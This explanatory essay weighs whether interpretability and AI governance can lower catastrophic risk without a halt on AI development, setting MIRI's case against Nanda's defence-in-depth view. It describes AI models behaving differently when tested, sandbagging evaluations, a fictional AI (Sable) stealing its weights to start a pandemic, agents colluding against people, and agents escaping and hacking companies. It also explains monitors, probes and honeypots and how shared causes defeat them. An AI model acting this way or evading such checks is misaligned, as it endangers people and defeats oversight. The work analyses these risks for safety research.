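# Can interpretability research and AI governance reduce catastrophic risk without a ban?

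## What the dispute is about

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI systems cause harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or extinction. Two lines of work aim to lower that risk. Interpretability researchers examine the insides of AI models, hoping to find dangerous tendencies before they do damage. In AI governance, companies and governments write rules for how developers test, describe and release their systems. Some researchers hold that neither can prevent a catastrophe and that only a stop to the development of more capable AI can. Others reply that imperfect measures still reduce the risk, and that the world needs them whether or not a stop ever comes.

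Both sides worry less about today's chatbots than about the superintelligence that may follow, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They do not all define catastrophe the same way. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by experts from Chinese and foreign institutions, counts any widespread, hard-to-reverse harm that could threaten humanity's long-term survival and development. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that campaigns for a stop, writes almost entirely about extinction. Because definitions differ, different groups' estimates of the probability of catastrophe cannot be compared directly.

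### How developers train a model

In ordinary software, a person writes each instruction. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei gives the example of a food-delivery app that lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function. Amodei heads Anthropic, a frontier AI company, and his point is that Anthropic's own products do not work this way.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of building a modern AI model. The developer starts with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight. During pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. A language model, for instance, predicts how a passage continues, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the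 real text and adjusts the weights slightly to bring the next prediction closer. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

The next stage is post-training. Developers show the model examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model's outputs are scored and an algorithm makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Human raters supply some of the scores, but scoring is often automatic in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Finally, developers connect the model to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer interface so that it can carry out long tasks with little supervision. They call such a system an agent.

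Developers choose the data, the scoring and the size of the network, and an algorithm finds the weights, which form an enormous table of numbers. No one writes down what the model will do in a given situation. Amodei concedes that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody knows precisely why it chose one word over another. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, that developers are "sort of growing" a model. MIRI's *The Problem* rests much of its case for a stop on the same observation, in nearly the same words. The head of a frontier company therefore agrees, on this point at least, with campaigners who want to end its main line of work.

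A score is only a proxy for what the developers want. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, and Bengio and colleagues describe two routes to it. One begins with a faulty score. In an experiment they cite, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that an answer was correct without making the answers correct more often. The other route can begin even with a good score. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. "Collect the coin" and "go to that spot" had produced identical behaviour throughout training, so the score could not distinguish between them. The concern is that a more capable system could make the same error and conceal it, or resist correction once people notice.

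### Interpretability, governance and a halt

A developer can try to learn what a trained model will do by giving it tasks and observing the results. Researchers call such tests black-box methods because they use only the model's inputs, its outputs and any reasoning it writes out. These tests can mislead because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common.

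Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computation. In Amodei's example, a model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. It activates a representation of Dallas, which triggers one for Texas, which together with "capital" triggers Austin. Researchers could follow those steps inside the network without relying on the model's own account of them. Amodei's long-term hope is a check-up, like a brain scan, that would have a high probability of revealing a model's tendencies to lie, seek power or give dangerous answers when users try to trick it.

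A partial measure is any step meant to lower risk while frontier development continues. Interpretability is one example, as are most forms of AI governance. A halt, by contrast, is an enforced stop to the development of more capable general AI, in one country or worldwide. A ban is a halt written into law. The table lists the options from least to most restrictive.

| Measure | What changes for the developer |
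|---|---|
| Interpretability research and voluntary testing | The company learns more about its model and takes on no new duty |
| Frontier safety framework | The company writes its own policy tying levels of capability to required safeguards, and can rewrite it |
| Disclosure law | The company must publish its safety practices but may otherwise carry on as before |
| Government access before release | Officials or outside testers examine the model first, and the release may have to wait |
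| Legal capability thresholds | The company must add protections once a model reaches a set level of dangerous ability |
| Pacing | Development continues, deliberately slowed |
| National halt | Developers in one country stop building more capable general models |
| International halt | Developers everywhere stop, under common enforcement |

In practice, most activity has been near the top of the table. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. They describe risk management as still largely voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are beginning to turn parts of it into law. Amodei argued in 2025 that legislation should require only disclosure, because the science of looking inside models was too young for legislators to know what else to require of companies.

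One proposal does not fit neatly into any row. MIRI, which is among the firmest advocates of a halt, wants governments to build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down frontier projects if they decide to. Governments would track the relevant hardware, confine advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites and decide in advance who gives the order. They could have all of this in place for years while development continued, and during that time it would function as a partial measure. MIRI recommends the off switch partly because it would help with lesser accidents, such as a flood of automated misinformation during a health emergency.

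### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that interpretability or regulation "works" may mean any of the following:

- partial measures, on their own, will prevent a catastrophe (the prevention claim);
- partial measures make a catastrophe less probable (the reduction claim);
- partial measures are worth having alongside a halt, or alongside a campaign for one (the complement claim).

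A person can reject the prevention claim and accept the other two without contradiction. Suppose, for illustration, that continued development carries a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe and that partial measures reduce it to 45 per cent. The reduction claim is then true, but the prevention claim is false because a 45 per cent chance of catastrophe is far from safe. Now suppose there is also a 30 per cent chance that governments impose a halt in time, and that a halt removes the danger completely. The overall risk is then 35 per cent without the partial measures (70 per cent of 50) and 31.5 per cent with them (70 per cent of 45). The measures are therefore worthwhile even to someone who puts most of their hope in a halt.

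This arithmetic takes the chance of a halt as fixed, an assumption that advocates of a halt have reason to question. If partial measures reassure governments, and the chance of a halt falls from 30 to 20 per cent as a result, the overall risk rises to 36 per cent, slightly higher than it would have been without the measures. One could also dispute the reduction claim itself, by arguing that the drop from 50 to 45 would shrink to almost nothing against a superintelligence. The two objections call for different evidence because the first is about politics and the second about technology.

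Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, rejects the prevention claim but still supports interpretability research. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he expects that no current line of research, including interpretability, will yield highly reliable ways of checking that a superintelligent system is safe. He suggests that "highly reliable" could roughly mean a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome. The essay recommends continued investment in interpretability as one layer of defence in depth, the use of several imperfect safeguards so that one catches what another misses. It also lists not building superintelligence among the remaining options.

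Amodei comes closer to the prevention claim. He calls progress in interpretability "not an all-or-nothing matter", since each advance improves the ability to diagnose problems. That amounts only to the reduction claim, but he also said he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years. MIRI said in its 2024 communications strategy that nothing less than a worldwide shutdown of frontier development would prevent destruction by misaligned AI. Taken alone, that statement contradicts the prevention claim but is consistent with the other two.

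### The main parties

*The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a range of competing voices in a debate that many people see as two-sided. Four groups matter most for the question of a halt.

MIRI and its allies want to stop the development of superintelligence. MIRI asks for a globally coordinated and enforced moratorium that lasts as long as necessary, and two of its leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, make the case in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act without waiting for another warning. Legislators have also taken up the idea. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports bills in Britain and the United States, including the American Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

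The frontier laboratories, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, keep building AI while they fund safety research and write frameworks. Amodei's 2025 essay explains the reasoning by comparing AI development to a bus that nobody can stop but people can steer. That confidence has since weakened somewhat. By September 2026, executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were calling for a slower pace, according to The Week's *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?* (2026). This goes well beyond disclosure but falls well short of a halt.

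A smaller group of interpretability researchers expects the tools to have limited reliability, and their view matters because they know the tools best. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explains why his team gave up trying to reverse-engineer models in favour of narrower work that it can test on today's systems. These researchers still think the work is just as necessary. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, quoted by VandeHei and Allen, said in September 2026 that investigating models for hidden faults was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, including interpretability.

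The last group doubts that catastrophe is a serious prospect, but its members disagree about nearly everything else. President Trump has called the warnings a "HOAX", as The Week reports. David Sacks, the White House's former AI lead, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, calling the idea of imminent human-level AI "effectively proven wrong". In September 2026, however, OpenAI's president said its newest model could qualify as human-level AI. AI ethics researchers share some of the scepticism about the pace of progress but want more regulation, aimed at harms that are already happening. For all of these people, the three claims matter little in practice.

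### What could count as evidence

Medical researchers can test a vaccine by comparing deaths among people who received it with deaths among people who did not. Nobody can test AI safeguards this way, because no AI catastrophe has happened, with or without them. Years without a catastrophe would be equally consistent with safeguards that worked, a danger that was never real, or models that were not yet capable enough to be dangerous, so no study can count the catastrophes that a framework or an interpretability tool prevented.

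The available evidence concerns only related questions. Some of it is theoretical argument about what a very capable system would probably do, given how training works. Amodei observes that some people find such arguments thoroughly compelling and others find them laughable. He attributes part of the disagreement to the opacity of the models, since researchers cannot catch a model thinking deceitful thoughts. Controlled experiments give firmer results. In one Anthropic experiment, a team deliberately trained a fault into a model and several other teams tried to identify it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Such an experiment measures a success rate, but only for a fault that people designed, in a model far weaker than the ones that cause the most concern.

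Incidents in which deployed models show faults are valuable because nobody planted the faults, but they are recorded only if somebody notices and reports them. Of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed, fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The history of company frameworks and laws can show whether developers changed their conduct, but it is harder to establish whether the change made anyone safer. Bengio and colleagues find that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of AI risk management remains limited. Expert forecasts are the only evidence that directly addresses the probability of catastrophe, and they are informed opinions about an unprecedented event.

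Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for proof may leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Advocates of a halt face it too, because no government has yet stopped frontier development. Any estimate of how well a halt would hold, or how much danger it would remove, therefore also relies on indirect evidence.

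## The argument that only a halt is enough

The case for a halt rests mostly on theoretical argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the best-known version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods and knowledge resembling today's, everyone on Earth will die. Kraus (2025) points out in a Lawfare review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, that Yudkowsky and Soares were not worried about any system that existed when they wrote. They want an international treaty under which governments would monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down research that could lead to superintelligence. MIRI has since drafted such an agreement.

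Yudkowsky and Soares do not number their premises, but their case against partial measures depends on five:

1. Nobody can retry after a first failure with a superintelligence.
2. Nobody can say in advance at what level of capability this condition begins.
3. Training does not reliably give an AI system the goals its developers intend.
4. Reading an AI system's mind is not the same as steering it.
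5. Competition pushes developers past warnings.

If all five hold, developers who carry on will eventually build a system that has the wrong goals and is strong enough to act on them, and they will not know beforehand which system it is. They may find the fault through interpretability but not know how to fix it, and competition from rivals gives them a reason to continue anyway.

### No second try

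Most engineering advances because people survive failures and can study them. Yudkowsky and Soares divide the development of superintelligence into a time "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, and a time "after", when it could do both. In a passage quoted in Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that "ideas and theories can only be tested before the gap" between these two periods, after which the same ideas have to work the first time.

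Yudkowsky and Soares compare making superintelligence safe with three kinds of engineering that leave little room for error. Defects in a distant space probe often appear only after launch. A nuclear reaction can escalate faster than its operators can respond. Computer security has to withstand an intelligent adversary searching for the rarest flaw, and with a superintelligence the adversary may be the system the safeguards are meant to contain. Kraus replies that such comparisons can mislead when a technology has no clear precedent. When Yudkowsky and Soares list ways in which superintelligence would be harder to handle than nuclear weapons, a critic can answer that nuclear weapons descend from lethal explosives and AI from fairly harmless chat assistants. The comparisons also do not establish the book's conclusion that only a halt is enough. Engineers get one attempt at landing a probe,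 but they still test on the ground because testing improves the odds of success.

A more direct objection is that the first failure might be survivable. In the book's long story, an AI called Sable steals a copy of its own weights, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus observes that people could make each step harder. Companies could guard the weights better, laboratories could tighten security, and cheap language models could continuously read a stronger system's memory and messages for signs of malice. Other AI agents, perhaps billions, might also oppose a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humans would not know how to steer those agents either, so the agents might collude with one another and exclude people.

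The outcome depends on how large the gap in ability is. Ordinary security might do little against a system far beyond human science, which could find methods no defender had imagined. If the system is only moderately superhuman, each obstacle adds a chance that its attempt fails where people can see it and still respond. Recoverable failures have already happened with weaker systems. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, recount how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. Investigators could examine those events afterwards. By the book's account, the events came before the gap, so they neither confirm nor refute the premise about what comes after it, though they do show that serious warnings can arrive early.

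### Where the danger begins

Yudkowsky and Soares argue against relying on each generation of AI to make the next one safer. An AI weak enough to test safely, they say, operates "under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. They liken relying on such tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed trials on Earth.

Kraus complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why the break should be so clean. He suggests that they may expect machine intelligence to leap ahead past some threshold, as human intelligence leapt ahead of chimpanzees'. MIRI's *The Problem* offers some evidence for a leap from the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never having won a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. If other abilities develop like this, the period in which AI is roughly as capable as people,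 and still safe to study, could be very short. But Go has fixed rules and an unambiguous score, and a program can play millions of games entirely on a computer, whereas developing a new weapon takes physical experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to save time on these experiments through simulation and faster laboratories of its own design. Kraus accepts that the gains could be large but doubts that they would make the hardest inventions easy.

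The second premise requires only that the threshold be unknown, which few dispute. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that their employers might be close to automating AI research and that nobody could easily predict how much this would speed up progress. Two forecasters differ on the chance that an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid progress driven by AI that improves AI, will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil puts the chance at around 20 per cent and Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent. Better testing may not settle such questions, because a model may deliberately underperform in a test, as MIRI's *Summary* of its governance research warns.

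However, a threshold can be unknown without being sharp. If capability grows in small steps, each set of safeguards faces a system only slightly stronger than the last, so failures in one set help predict failures in the next. A sudden jump would make those earlier failures much less informative. Not knowing where the threshold lies is a good reason for a wide safety margin, but the claim that step-by-step work will fail also assumes a sudden jump.

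### Whether training gives an AI the intended goals

Yudkowsky and Soares say an AI "wants" something if it acts as though it did. A chess engine wants to win in this sense because it defends its pieces and sets traps, which leads to winning. They expect any AI trained to succeed at long, difficult tasks to acquire wants of this kind, but it is harder to control which ones. Natural selection favoured people who survived and reproduced, but it also left them with a craving for ice cream. Training for helpfulness may likewise produce drives that coincide with helpfulness only during training, just as an agent trained to collect a coin learned to go where the coin usually lay. MIRI considers it "very likely" that a superintelligence would pursue the wrong goals.

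Kraus identifies an obvious weakness in the analogy with evolution. AI developers can supervise training, pause it to check the results and add clever test cases, whereas no engineer did this for evolution. Developers also need to sell products that customers find useful and that comply with the law. Most current models behave well most of the time. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about how much can be inferred from this about future AIs that would far outnumber and outthink people. Behaviour alone cannot settle the matter, since a model that has learned decent goals and a model that cooperates because it is weak will act alike while both are weak.

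Kraus thinks the best reason for optimism may be that AI could speed up alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue intended goals. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that any AI able to solve the problem on its own would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people cannot tell correct proposals from incorrect ones. Kraus finds the second claim rather bold, and he sees no way to rule out an AI that is both capable enough to contribute useful ideas and safe enough to use.

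Yudkowsky's position had not softened by August 2026, when he debated Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of an organisation called Resolution. He said that aligning a superintelligence was "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions", according to gustaf's *Transcript: Yudkowsky & Irving debate scalable oversight* (2026). Irving, who had worked at several AI laboratories and at Britain's AI Security Institute, signalled strong disagreement. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes a position between theirs in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Lifland does not believe that developers are only a year or two from aligning superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI doing some of the research, and thinks many years of slowdown are necessary.

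The evidence therefore supports the premise with the word "reliably" in it, because no one has a method that dependably produces the intended goals in a very capable system. Informed people still disagree widely on the separate question of whether all available methods would fail.

### Reading is not steering

Yudkowsky and Soares consider partial measures inadequate, but they call themselves fans of interpretability research. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the book's online supplement, they recall telling a major philanthropic foundation a decade earlier that it should absolutely spend a billion dollars on interpretability if it could find a way to. They reasoned that proven researchers could readily move into the field, and that a foundation could tell good work from bad more easily than in MIRI's stranger line of research. The foundation did not spend the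 money, and they say they would still recommend doing so.

Yudkowsky and Soares object that interpretability research has too far to go. They guess, without a calculation, that researchers have covered between 1/50th and 1/5,000th of the distance to a science that could handle AI's hardest problems. Their example of real understanding is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could have explained the entire meaning of every number inside it and predicted with some confidence how changing a number would change its play. Interpretability researchers more often find that a number has something to do with a concept, much as a biochemist might suspect that a protein is involved in Parkinson's disease. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate, again without a calculation, that all the field's achievements amount to less than a thousandth of the Deep Blue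 standard.

They still describe one achievement with real admiration. In 2024 people were passing around a question that language models got wrong: which is bigger, 9.9 or 9.11? The models chose 9.11. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, examined a small model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, in the following way:

1. For every position in the network where an activation could appear, they recorded which words and sentences produced the strongest values.
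2. They trained a second AI to summarise those records in English.
3. They put the question to the small model, received the wrong answer and looked up the positions that had been most active, especially at the word "bigger".
4. The summaries linked some of those positions to the attacks of 11 September 2001, to dates in general and to Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9.
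5. They suppressed the activations for dates and verses, and the model answered correctly.

Yudkowsky applauded as soon as the demonstration ended, because he had never seen anyone trace a mistaken thought inside a language model and remove it. He noted that a programmer could have fixed the same fault in five lines of ordinary code. He added that knowing something about millions of positions falls short of knowing everything about one.

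Transluce's demonstration complicates the premise it accompanies, because the researchers read the model and then steered it, so reading can sometimes lead directly to a repair. However, they already knew the correct answer and could see at once whether the repair had worked. Overseers of a superintelligence would lack that advantage, and there may be no such check for a plan that no human fully understands. Researchers also usually study activations, which show what a model is computing at a given moment. It is harder to explain why training produced a model that computes this, and anyone who wants to give the next model better goals needs that explanation.

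Governments have already heard false claims about this work. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, told the US president in 2023, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI's hidden reasoning. Neel Nanda responded that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false. A partner at the firm later admitted, when pressed, that the statement was untrue.

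Interpretability could also reduce risk even if developers can only read a model and not steer it, provided they stop when they see something alarming. A smoke alarm is likewise useful if people leave the building when it sounds. In the story, Sable starts to think in a language that its overseers have not deciphered. Kraus argues that more cautious researchers would have treated this as a warning, and that Sable might have struggled to hide its misalignment.

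### Competition and warnings

*Pacing the Frontier* states that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei (2026) acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a commercial "race to the bottom" can make the dangers of AI more acute. Anthropic had hoped to start a race to the top, in which companies would compete on safety. Philbrick (2026) reported in Slate's newsletter that Jacob Coxon, who trained new models at Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly.

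Soares is also critical of the regulation that the companies support. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which he signed, was issued in light of Anthropic's public offering of shares and accuses the company of quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". Irving signed it too, so one can distrust a leading developer without sharing Yudkowsky and Soares's view that alignment is out of reach.

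The same months also provide evidence on the other side. More than a thousand employees asked for tools to slow frontier AI development, and the head of a leading company wrote that capabilities must improve more slowly. Yudkowsky and colleagues themselves mention that, after building a model with the hacking ability of a nation state, Anthropic set up a programme in April 2026 to prevent a cybersecurity crisis. In another post that autumn, MIRI wrote that "the global conversation on AI has begun". These developments are hard to reconcile with the Sable story, in which an AI can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem still open when the book appeared, yet its makers do no real safety testing and no meaningful regulation exists. Kraus had called those assumptions unrealistic in 2025 and expected public alarm to prompt governments to act. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity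 "isn't great at responding to shocks", a generalisation that Kraus thinks would need a book of its own.

Talk of slowing down still falls short of a halt. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland doubts that one country could slow down for long enough, because the American lead over China is much shorter than the years he considers necessary. Competition clearly pushes developers to continue despite some warnings, but this has not yet been tested by a warning that nearly everyone in the industry regards as decisive.

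### MIRI's four scenarios

The book is mostly about technology, but *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) applies the same outlook to politics. This research agenda, written for MIRI's Technical Governance Team, represents the team's views rather than those of MIRI as a whole. It lists about 400 research questions, sorts possible government responses to advanced AI into four scenarios, and rates each scenario for four dangers. One of these is lock-in, which means that the world becomes stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

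| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

Under a light-touch approach, governments leave most decisions to AI companies. MIRI considered this close to the actual situation in April 2026. Barnett and Scher expect companies to race each other with security too weak to keep foreign states from stealing their models. Some developers would also release powerful models openly, which could help terrorists make biological weapons. Barnett and Scher believe such weapons are easier to build than to defend against. They doubt the arrangement can last, since governments will want more control once AI matters to their armed forces.

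In the second scenario, the US government takes charge, tightens security, restricts exports and tries to reach superintelligence first. Limiting who has the technology reduces misuse. But for the plan to succeed, the United States must maintain its lead, avoid sabotage and war, control an extremely rapid burst of AI progress and convert its technical advantage into stable power. MIRI argues that even if the United States completely succeeded against rival countries, its success would not last, because the AI systems would end up with the power.

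Great powers might instead hold each other back by threatening to disrupt any project that gets too far ahead. They could use cyberattacks or, in extreme cases, destroy data centres. This requires little trust, but each state must be able to see its rivals' progress and act before they gain a decisive advantage. The threats could also start a war, and countries that had given up seeking military dominance might still build dangerous systems for economic reasons.

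Barnett and Scher favour the last scenario, in which countries first build an off switch and later use it for a halt that might last decades. They concede that this would be difficult to implement and would delay the benefits of AI. They also call the strategy incomplete, since somebody must eventually decide how development resumes. Lock-in remains a medium risk in this scenario. In a later summary, MIRI acknowledges that any coordination leaves control over AI with fewer parties, and considers the danger greater if one country already dominates when the halt begins. MIRI also makes a stronger claim than Barnett and Scher, calling a global halt the "only sufficient response", with an off switch as the first step if a halt is not yet politically feasible.

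In September 2025, MIRI considered regulation much stricter than anything in the first two scenarios, with a single frontier project under tight international control and all other development banned. It still judged that "by far the likeliest outcome" was that everyone dies. The project would have no legal competitors, so competition cannot explain this judgment. MIRI's pessimism about regulation comes mainly from its technical premises, especially that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the intended goals. A reader who rejects those premises has much less reason to accept the ratings in the table.

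The ratings are MIRI's judgments and come without probabilities, but they differ among the three scenarios that MIRI rejects. The risk of misuse falls from high to low when a government replaces the light touch with a national project, and the risk of loss of control falls from high to medium under mutual threats of sabotage. By MIRI's own ratings, then, measures short of an agreed halt can change the risk, though they sometimes increase the danger of war. There are also options outside the four scenarios. RAND, an American research organisation, recommends a "Freedom of Action" strategy, and Clark (2026) summarises it in *Import AI 473*. The United States would invest in AI safety, in technology to verify possible agreements and in emergency plans, while continuing to seek geopolitical advantage. Much of that technology would also be useful for an off switch.

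### How certain the premises must be

Calling partial measures insufficient rejects only the prevention claim. Calling them useless rejects the reduction claim as well, and that requires much stronger premises, because a safeguard reduces risk if it works even occasionally. Suppose that a system has a fatal fault. Let *d* be the chance that overseers detect it in time, *r* the chance that developers can then repair it, and *s* the chance that they stop the project if they cannot. The share of catastrophes that the safeguard averts is

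*d* × (*r* + (1 − *r*) × *s*).

With invented but pessimistic values of 30 per cent for detection, 5 per cent for repair and 10 per cent for stopping, the result is 0.30 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10), or a little over 4 per cent. That is not safe, but the result is zero only if detection never works or if neither repair nor stopping ever happens. The table applies the same reasoning to each premise.

| Premise | Enough for "insufficient" | Required for "useless" |
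|---|---|---|
| No second try | A failure would probably be final | Near-certainty, and no preparation improves the first try |
| Unknown threshold | Developers could cross it unawares | Near-certainty that earlier tests carry no useful information |
| Training is unreliable | A substantial chance of wrong goals | Near-certainty that no safeguard leads to better training |
| Reading is not steering | Researchers often cannot repair what they find | Near-certainty that they never can |
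| Competition overrides warnings | Developers often continue | Near-certainty that no finding or law ever stops them |

The evidence makes most of the middle column plausible but does not come close to establishing the right-hand column. Two entries in the right-hand column already face small-scale counterexamples: Transluce's researchers repaired what they found, and Anthropic changed its plans after finding a dangerous ability. Neither case involved a superintelligence, so a defender of "useless" could still predict that no such success will carry over to one, but that prediction would itself need to be nearly certain.

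Several critics think that even the book's main thesis claims too much certainty. Chilson (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares support an extraordinary claim with a chain of thought experiments instead of extraordinary evidence. If the five premises were independent and each had a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 59 per cent. The true figure could be higher because the premises are linked, since an AI far beyond human ability would make several of them more likely at once. A more sympathetic reviewer, in *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would insert "probably" before "dies" and otherwise agrees. Even a much smaller probability could justify drastic action, and Kraus, who finds the thesis unproven, accepts that a "small" chance of extinction is arguably too high.

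## The argument that imperfect safeguards lower the odds

Neel Nanda shares much of Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism about safety guarantees, but he concludes that developers should do as much as they can now to improve the odds. In a May 2025 essay, he argues that if people do build a superintelligence, they will have to either rely on earlier AI systems to find better safeguards or deploy it without fully reliable ones and "roll the dice".

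His argument supports the reduction claim in two ways. First, weak safeguards can add up to a stronger one if they miss different cases. Second, the systems that come before superintelligence may be very dangerous in their own right but much easier to check.

### Adding up weak signals

Nanda distinguishes evaluation, which can take a lot of time and compute, from monitoring, which must use little compute because it runs whenever the system is in use. For monitoring, he suggests starting with a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to recognise a known pattern in a model's activations. A probe uses so little compute that it can screen everything and trigger a more intensive check, such as a second language model that reads the chain of thought, when something looks wrong. His black-box methods include putting the same question to many copies of a model that cannot coordinate their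 answers, and setting up honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave. Interpretability could also strengthen these tests, for instance by letting researchers change whether a model believes it is being tested.

Interpretability does not have to be the most accurate method available for this argument to hold. Nanda doubts that it can be, partly because researchers can never be sure they have found everything in a network. But a method that misses a great deal still helps if other methods catch what it misses. Nanda told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2025 that even finding deceptive AI "mediumly reliably" would be "incredibly helpful".

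Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* turns the same idea into a development plan, named after the bumpers in a bowling lane. Developers would audit a model at several points during training, using many methods in parallel. If they found a warning sign, they would look for the cause, rewind the training and try again. They would also keep monitoring the model after release. The essay proposes about half a dozen safeguards, none reliable enough on its own, and predicts that together they would catch potentially catastrophic misalignment in any plausible AI of roughly human-expert ability. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) also rejects the hope that one brilliant idea will solve the problem.

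### What independence is worth

Suppose that three safeguards each miss 10 per cent of dangerous cases. If their misses are unrelated, all three fail together in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of cases, or 0.1 per cent. Now suppose that a shared cause, such as a model's ability to recognise tests, defeats all three in 5 per cent of cases, and that they fail independently in the rest. The joint miss rate becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, which is about 5.1 per cent and roughly fifty times worse. This is common-cause failure. More generally, if *c* is the probability of the shared cause, *m* is each safeguard's miss rate in the remaining cases and *k* is the number of safeguards, the joint miss rate is

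*c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*ᵏ.

The table keeps *m* at 10 per cent and varies the shared cause.

| Probability of the shared cause | Missed by one safeguard | Missed by all three |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 55% | 50.05% |
| 99% | 99.1% | 99.001% |

If a shared cause defeats every safeguard 5 per cent of the time, three safeguards still prevent almost two thirds of the failures that one would allow. Adding a fourth of the same kind would lower the joint miss rate only from 5.10 to 5.01 per cent, while making the shared cause half as likely would lower it to 2.6 per cent. A developer in that position should work on the shared cause instead of adding layers.

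Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, and once in ten if they were perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai then assessed seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, including sudden jumps in capability, collusion between AI systems and deception that emerges early in training. Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model all fit easily into current practice, and these three techniques shared almost all their weaknesses.

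Representation engineering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations, differed from the other techniques in the conditions that could defeat it. Dung and Mai therefore tentatively agree with Nanda that interpretability should be among the safeguards. But they list early deception as one of the conditions that could defeat it, and deception is what many people most want interpretability to catch. Their comparison rests on reasoned judgment about each technique, and they call it highly exploratory. It covers training methods but not monitoring or safety tests.

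### How often safeguards fail together

Researchers have begun to measure the overlap directly. They usually report a correlation, written ρ, which is 0 when two safeguards' errors are unrelated and rises as the errors coincide. If the safeguards miss dangerous cases at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, both miss the same case at a rate of

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Two safeguards that each miss 10 per cent of cases would together miss 1 per cent if their misses were uncorrelated (ρ = 0), and 6.4 per cent if ρ were 0.6. In the second case, replacing one of them with a safeguard that misses 30 per cent, but independently of the other, would lower the joint rate to 3 per cent. This is why Nanda is willing to use an unreliable method that works differently from the rest.

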